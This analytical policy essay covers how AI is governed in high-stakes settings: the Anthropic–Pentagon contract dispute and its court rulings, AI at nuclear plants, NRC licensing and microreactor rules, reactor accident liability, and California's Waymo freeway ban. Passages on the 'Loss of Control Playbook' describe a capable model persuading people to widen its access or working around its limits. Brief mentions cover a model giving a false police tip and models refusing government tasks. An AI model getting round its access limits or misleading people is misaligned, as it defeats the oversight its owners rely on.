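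Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She struck down Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to military contractors and one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. The official justification was a four-page memo in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Judge Lin found no evidence that it could. Anthropic cannot access or shut down a model after delivering it, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

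On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. One example is probably from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts in 2025. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority decided that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

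The courts disagree about the government's motive, but their views of the technical risk are easier to reconcile. The law before Judge Lin concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one before the appeals court covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeals court's majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might change Claude's design to keep it from doing what the Pentagon wanted. Anthropic can't alter a model already in use, but it could make such a change when training its next one. Tests would probably catch a model that openly refused common military tasks, but they can't cover every situation in a war. The same is true of other companies' models.

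On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

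### Who should decide

A company that could forbid a lawful military operation would have unelected power over national defence. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but the public can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this argument in April, saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

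There is also a practical argument against letting companies set the limits: a commander has to know before an operation whether the equipment will work. If a system combines products from ten companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses, somebody has to check every plan against ten lists. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the court's majority worried that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses after the military has come to depend on it.

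A supplier that refuses a use restricts only its own product, and the military can buy another. A manufacturer can warn that an engine will fail above a certain temperature without trying to direct military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that using it would endanger civilians and American troops. He told the Pentagon that the limits came from what Anthropic knew about its models' failures, which the military would otherwise have to discover for itself. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, which it had not accepted, and promised an orderly handover if it preferred another supplier.

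That argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main objection was that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A more reliable model would be better at this. Anthropic's best defence for objecting to something the law permits is that nobody has to help with what they think is wrong. That justifies turning down the work, but it doesn't oblige the Pentagon to keep buying on Anthropic's terms.

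Even Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said the solution was to cancel the contract. The two principles don't conflict if the parties can separate, but they did here because the Pentagon had built Claude into its systems and couldn't replace it immediately, and because the government then punished the company as well as dropping it.

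### What other companies accepted

In February, officials said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted an "all lawful purposes" clause for unclassified work, and that xAI had also accepted it for classified systems. None of the companies responded to questions about this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Hegseth's January order required the clause in any new contract, so later agreements presumably contain it.

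OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the deal apparently included a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater", but he was describing a rival that had just gained from his company's loss. A technical layer can in principle block a request, which Anthropic's clauses couldn't do. How much protection it gives depends on what it blocks and who can turn it off.

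A clause that allows all lawful uses is only as strict as the law, so it permits the purchases of personal data that Amodei objected to. The American commitment to human control of nuclear weapons is mostly a matter of policy, which the government could change without its suppliers' consent. If a contract excluded a particular use, the government would at least have to renegotiate or find another company.

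Anthropic's own limits did not restrict most nuclear uses of Claude. Its ban on lethal autonomous warfare would presumably have covered an automatic nuclear launch, but AI is more likely to influence nuclear decisions through advice to the people who make them. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, and Amodei listed operational planning among the military's uses of Claude. An analyst could have used Claude to write a false report about a ship's cargo without breaking the contract.

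### Whether refusal can work

The unilateralist's curse also applies to suppliers, with the added incentive that a company willing to act gets paid. If *n* companies could supply an AI model for some military use, and each would independently refuse with probability *q*, the chance that they all refuse is *q*^*n*. With four companies that are each equally likely to refuse or accept, that chance is about 6 per cent. Even if each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one accepts. Competitive pressure, as in the race model, probably lowers *q* further.

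Refusals are more effective when companies share a reason for them. Suppose each of the four companies had an even chance of refusing a particular use. The chance that all four refused would be about 6 per cent if they decided independently, but 50 per cent if they all followed the same technical standard. In 2026 there was no such standard, and one company refused the Pentagon's terms while its main rivals accepted them.

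The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Michael said about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other companies' models. Maven had switched months earlier. The six-month phase-out had ended two weeks before Michael spoke, so the change took only slightly longer than planned. He said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he had a clear interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and did in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. That difference reflects the government's software, which did not let the official build agents, as much as the models.

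Anthropic had the most leverage at the start, when Claude was one of very few AI models available on classified networks. Michael now thinks relying on one model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because a supplier can fall behind its competitors. He is probably right, and using several suppliers also protects the military if one fails. But each new supplier raises *n*, so the next company to refuse will have less influence than Anthropic had.

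A company with no real competitor has more influence, but the government also has more reason to compel it. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, though experts disagreed about whether the law would apply, and he did not carry out the threat. Anthropic's Mythos model shows how much influence a hard-to-replace product can give a company. In April, weeks after the blacklisting, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, which Anthropic was offering for cyber defence. According to news reports cited by Judge Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

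The cost of refusing also affects *q*. A company with billions in other revenue can afford to lose $100 million a year, but a ban that also drives away its other customers is much harder to survive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the September ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment. If that fear cut each company's chance of refusing from 50 per cent to 20 per cent, the chance that all four refused would fall from 1 in 16 to 1 in 625.

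A company's refusal could even increase the danger if the work goes to a less reliable model. Amodei's warning was about advanced AI in general, so if he is right, the models that replace Claude are not ready for autonomous weapons either.

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has since used a competitor's model for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that choose their own targets. Nobody can therefore show that Anthropic's refusal prevented either use, or that the switch to other suppliers led to one. The refusal did make the terms public. The Pentagon had to state that it wanted neither use, and two courts examined how it treats a supplier that refuses. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of retired senior officers. Staff at the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms may later resist particular uses, even though their employers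 have promised to allow those uses.

An article in *Lawfare*, which Albergotti cites, objected that a defence secretary and a start-up's chief executive were haggling over rules that Congress should set. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company won the contract, so the limits would apply even if a supplier were willing to work without them. Congress could still repeal the statute, but only by a public vote.

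## Licences and access limits for critical systems run for profit

Congress has regulated civil nuclear power since the 1950s. Private companies own most American reactors and run them for profit, but they need licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can reject a design, fine an owner or order a reactor to shut down. Unlike a missile force, reactor owners have a commercial motive, and their regulator is much stricter than a trading firm's. If licensing can stop profit-seeking companies from carelessly connecting AI to critical systems, it should work for reactors.

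### What AI is worth to a reactor owner

Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the Californian coast, produces nearly a tenth of the state's electricity, according to the Department of Energy. In November 2024 its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), announced a deal to install Neutron Enterprise, a tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, and called it the first generative AI to run on site at an American nuclear plant. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reported that the tool ran on eight Nvidia H100 chips and was for now used only to help workers navigate technical documents, which is among the mildest forms of advisory use.

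Even so, Neutron could save a lot of time. Zawalick, a Diablo Canyon executive, told Business Insider (2026) that collecting the documents staff needed before starting one valve repair would normally have taken about 180 days, and that a team of the same size could do it in 40 with Neutron. Atomic Canyon has since launched an assistant for the whole American nuclear fleet, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

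AI that shortens maintenance could be worth more. Diablo Canyon can generate 2,256 megawatts, so at $50 per megawatt-hour, closing the whole plant for a day would lose about $2.7 million in sales. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* describes software that helps engineers review component inspections when a slow review could delay the whole schedule. The software flags possible problems and people decide what to do about them. Companies have presented similar tools at public meetings listed in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. Westinghouse, for example, described machine learning that plans how to arrange the fuel in a reactor core. The agendas don't show how widely the tools are used, but most would help with paperwork, inspection or planning.

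Labour is another large cost. An existing plant can use AI to employ fewer people in its records office, but it must still staff its control room, because federal rules allow only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls and set a minimum number for each shift. Automatic systems can shut a reactor down without an operator. As with nuclear weapons, automation is allowed to do more to stop the process than to start it. Executives at Diablo Canyon and Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that Neutron might eventually play a more direct part in plant operations. Using it to handle the controls would require the NRC to change its rules or grant an exemption.

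### What the NRC has to approve

An owner needs the NRC's approval to build or run a reactor, change the terms of its licence or raise its maximum power. Many smaller changes don't need approval. Under NRC rule 50.59, the owner's engineers check whether a proposed change could affect anything the plant's safety analysis relies on. If it could, they evaluate it against eight criteria, such as whether it would make an accident more than minimally more likely. The owner has to ask the NRC only if the change fails this evaluation or conflicts with the licence. A tool that only finds documents doesn't change anything in the reactor, so it should rarely need approval.

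AI companies now want to help with the screening itself. At an NRC workshop, one vendor presented AI screening as ready to use. The vendor considered full evaluations harder because they depend on unwritten knowledge and sometimes new calculations, and because it is difficult to hold a language model to the rigour of human engineers.

The easier task may be more dangerous to automate. If a model wrongly screens out a change, nobody does the full evaluation or asks the NRC. An engineer still has to approve the result, but may not check it carefully after seeing the model get 200 screenings right.

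The NRC has no regulations written specifically for AI. In October 2024 it published an assessment of its existing regulations and more than 500 guides, which it still describes as "generally sufficient". According to NEI Magazine, the Southwest Research Institute, which did the analysis, found possible gaps in 71 guides. Many of these guides assume that a person will do some task, such as a periodic test. Most of the regulations require only that the task gets done, so they would allow AI to do it, although their writers probably never considered the possibility. But some require models of a reactor's emergency cooling and of how well its metal resists cracking to be based on physics, so a neural network trained only on past data would not qualify.

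The NRC says its rules are sufficient and admits that it has none for AI. Fierce Network's *Op-Ed* calls this a contradiction, but both statements can be true, because an owner who wants to put a neural network in a safety system has to show that the system will work, as with any other software. The owner, rather than the regulator, therefore has to resolve the problem if nobody can explain the network.

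But Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that when general rules come without guidance on AI, applicants and reviewers both find it hard to tell whether an application is complete. The NRC's working group preferred to write such guidance, and ranked new regulations among its least favoured options, along with making no changes. Guidance is quicker to write and revise than a regulation, but it doesn't bind owners in the same way.

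### AI on both sides of an application

An application for a new reactor can run to thousands of pages, and developers want AI to write some of them. In 2026 the Department of Energy finished a trial in which a tool from Everstar drafted one chapter, according to the American Nuclear Society. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) describes a model that Atomic Canyon trained on more than 50 million pages of Nuclear Regulatory Commission documents, using computers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Stephen Streiffer, the laboratory's director, said people would still do the final validation, and AI would help both the builder and the regulator make sure the safety analysis had no gaps.

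A model can help by comparing a draft licence application with earlier ones and flagging that the section on flooding is missing. It is less likely to flag a hazard that no earlier application mentions, and a new design may well have one. Writing a safety analysis also helps engineers find weaknesses in their design, and they may find fewer if they only edit a draft that already reads well.

The NRC's reviewers also have an AI tool, which the agency's staff built to help them assess requests to raise a reactor's power. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, Nakanishi explains that the tool works from selected documents and prepared prompts so that reviewers can trace its answers, and describes it as supporting professional judgement, not replacing it.

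The applicant's tool and the reviewer's tool may miss the same hazards if both depend on the same archive. Suppose the drafting tool leaves out a hazard in one application in 100, and a reviewer would miss the omission one time in 20. If their mistakes are independent, one application in 2,000 passes review with the hazard missing. If the reviewer trusts a model that makes the same mistakes as the drafting tool, the rate could be nearly one in 100.

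### Reactors with no operator on site

The NRC has also proposed letting some reactors run without anyone at the controls. Part 57, a set of rules the NRC (2026) announced in April, is for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. Developers could ask for approval of fleets of identical reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework*.

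Under the proposal described in Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, an applicant for a microreactor licence would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan. The reactor could hold at most 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium. If the reactor would stay within the dose limit without operator action, its operators could work under a general licence instead of individual NRC licences. The proposal would allow remote and autonomous operation, and one person might oversee several reactors.

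Crew size matters a great deal to these businesses. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a 5-megawatt reactor would sell about $6,000 worth of electricity a day. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, who at $200,000 a year each would cost about $2,700 a day.

Supporters say the rules for large reactors don't fit small ones. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* cites an NRC and industry estimate that the change would save $3.76 billion to $11.84 billion. "Regulatory uncertainty is capital risk," Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters, adding that America urgently needs more electricity, partly for AI data centres. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that the full licensing process may add cost and delay to small reactors without making them correspondingly safer, and cites decades of experience with university research reactors.

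The best safety argument for Part 57 is that it relies more on physics than on software. Many microreactors would cool themselves by gravity and natural convection. If that works as their designers expect, a mistake by an AI controller could ruin the reactor but not seriously harm people nearby. By this reasoning, it matters less whether anyone can explain what the AI does.

The level of protection then depends on the dose estimate. An applicant may base it on the worst "credible" accident, leaving out scenarios that seem physically unrealistic, so somebody has to judge what is credible. A low estimate would also relax other protections. The NRC would not define an emergency planning zone around these reactors, and some owners could have lighter security or write their own drug-testing programmes for staff. If the estimate were too low, the public would be underprotected in several ways at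 once.

Remote operation also removes one of the best defences against hackers and against AI agents that break into other organisations' computers, because a plant run from a distance can't be isolated from outside networks. A fleet of identical reactors could also share a single software fault. The NRC asked the public whether it should allow remote and autonomous operation and what extra safeguards they would need. The Breakthrough Institute, which is broadly sympathetic to the proposal, thinks its success will depend partly on the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation.

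Part 57, a response to Executive Order 14300, was apparently still a proposal in late October 2026. The order tells the NRC to speed up licensing. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) describes a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the agency had finalised under the order. That rule lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects.

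In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts, which will now concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technology and other safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. The first autonomous reactor would presumably count as novel, but the twentieth might not, even if it ran a later version of the software.

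### Who would pay for an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 determines who pays for a serious accident at a licensed reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of funding. The first is $500 million of private insurance bought for each site. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 per cent surcharge if necessary. Together, the layers provide up to about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would decide whether to provide more, and the Act doesn't specify where that money would come from.

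An accident at one of Diablo Canyon's reactors that did $100 billion of damage outside the plant would divide up like this:

| Who bears the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| The site's private insurers | $0.5 billion |
| PG&E, for its two reactors | $0.3 billion |
| Owners of the other 93 reactors | $15.4 billion |
| Victims, or taxpayers if Congress steps in | $83.7 billion |

PG&E's contribution would be about a third of 1 per cent of the damage. PG&E would also lose the plant, which gives it a much stronger reason to be careful. (The NRC separately requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up the site.) If the plant is worth $10 billion to PG&E, and an AI maintenance tool raises the chance of the accident by one in a million a year, the expected damage outside the plant rises by $100,000 a year, but PG&E's own expected loss rises by only about $10,300. A tool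 that saved $50,000 a year would therefore be a good investment for PG&E even though it left society worse off, as in the decision rule for a firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause.

Insurers could correct some of this by charging riskier plants more, if they noticed the risk. But they cover only the first $500 million, and the average site paid about $1.5 million for that coverage in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

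Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst possible accidents. Supporters reply that victims can count on being paid, and sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. After a severe release, owners must give up most of their legal defences. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and eventually paid about $71 million. No American accident has ever used up the first layer. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

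Abolishing the cap would help victims less than it might seem, because a company that owed $100 billion would go bankrupt long before it had paid, and victims would lose the $15.4 billion from other owners. The shared layer also gives each owner a financial reason to care how safely its competitors run their plants, since an accident anywhere could cost it up to $165.9 million per reactor. Few other industries have a similar arrangement. For example, a hospital group doesn't have to pay when a rival's AI harms a patient.

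The scheme provides less coverage for microreactors. Those under 100 megawatts don't contribute to the shared layer, and total liability for each accident is capped at $560 million. Their owners need at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government pays the rest up to the cap. So the reactors most likely to run without an operator on site would have the least private money available to cover an accident. Their accidents should also be much smaller, if the dose estimates are right.

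### California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving

California regulates driverless taxis through permits, which let it respond quickly in November 2026 by banning Waymo, the largest American operator, from state freeways. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

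On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order restricted the company's permits for passenger service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The department said Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo told Paoletto that nobody had been hurt and no vehicles had collided on Route 101 (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

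Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in every other state too. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California halt was its second there that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that holds on freeways, the ban could cause injuries by sending passengers back to ordinary cars. But a car can drive very well on city streets and still not recognise a closed lane. Road workers would bear that risk without having chosen to ride in a Waymo.

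The department didn't have to wait for a death or prove what had gone wrong in the software. It could also restrict only the dangerous activity, so Waymo's taxis kept running on city streets. This worked partly because the cars are easy to see. Another driver filmed the one that tried to pass the police. Bad advice from an AI model in a hospital or control room attracts much less attention.

### Rules for the AI itself

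The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers many industries but not military AI. It treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier has to manage the system's risks, document how it works, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act also requires that overseers be made aware of automation bias. Unlike an American reactor owner, the supplier can usually check its own compliance without a regulator's prior approval. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027.

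Developers can also restrict who gets their most capable models. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Like the screening of people who work with nuclear weapons, the application process limits how many people could misuse the technology. However, Anthropic both decides who qualifies and earns money from each approval.

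The US government has shown that it can compel companies to restrict their models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice. The system is blunt because withdrawing a model takes it away from everyone, including people who use it to write letters, whereas California could ban Waymo from one kind of road.

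*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting what each AI system can do where it is used. The paper comes from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour. Researchers disagree about which abilities, and how much of each, would let an AI system escape human control. The proposal doesn't depend on settling that question because it focuses on things an owner can decide.

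The owner first chooses the deployment context, meaning the task and the setting. Transcribing an army's old documents carries much less risk than helping to choose its targets. The owner also decides the system's "affordances", or means of affecting the world, such as an email account or internet access. Permissions determine what the system may do with them. For example, an AI system with access to a social media site might be allowed to read posts but not publish any. Stix and colleagues want owners to grant only what the task requires and to work out how a failure could spread to other systems. They would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

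Under this approach, Neutron could read Diablo Canyon's records but could not alter a work order or send a command to a pump. The approach would also have prevented Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, because an owner following the *Playbook* would have given Claude no permissions at first and then added only those the test needed.

Stix and colleagues expect access limits to weaken over time. Restrictions make a system less useful, so owners will face commercial and strategic pressure to loosen them, and a more capable model might persuade people to give it more access or find its own way around the limits. The limits are also voluntary unless somebody enforces them. The NRC could write them into a reactor's licence, but in most businesses the manager who sets the system's permissions also benefits from making them broad.

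### Warheads can be counted, but software can be copied

Nuclear weapons are unusually easy to control. Nine governments own all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, and making another takes rare material and a large industry. Even when the US Air Force lost track of six warheads in 2007, it had them back within two days, and nobody could have copied them in the meantime.

An AI model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it in hours for almost nothing. A theft may go unnoticed because the owner still has the original. The government's order to Anthropic to withdraw a model worked because customers reach the company's models through computers that it or its partners control. The order would have achieved very little if people had already downloaded the model. Custody, the basis of nuclear weapon surety, therefore works for a model only while its developer keeps the file secret.

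A model can open a valve in a power station only if somebody connects it to the valve. Power stations are large and hard to hide, and they can't be copied as models can. The United States has 94 operating reactors, and the NRC knows where each one is and who is responsible for it. Regulators of stock exchanges and airlines are in a similar position. They can let companies use any model for office work and still require approval before a company connects one to equipment that could kill people. This part of nuclear control transfers well because regulators can restrict the connection without knowing how many copies of the model exist.

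Licensing works less well in industries with thousands of sites. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, and at each one many people can install software or paste a patient's record into a chatbot. No regulator could review every such connection in advance. A regulator could concentrate on equipment that acts directly on patients, such as infusion pumps, but would still miss cases where a doctor accepts a model's advice without checking it.

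Governments could also control AI through computing hardware. Training one of the most capable models takes many thousands of advanced chips. A few companies design them, one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of them, and that manufacturer depends on machines that only one Dutch company can build. The chips are therefore far easier to count and restrict than software, and the United States already limits their export.

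But controls on chips affect who can train a powerful model much more than who can use one. A government that watched every data centre with 10,000 chips or more would not notice Diablo Canyon's tool, which had only eight chips to run on, or an engineer who ran a small downloaded model on an office computer and connected it to a town's water pumps. If the water company needs no licence for that connection, only the permissions the company itself has set can prevent it.
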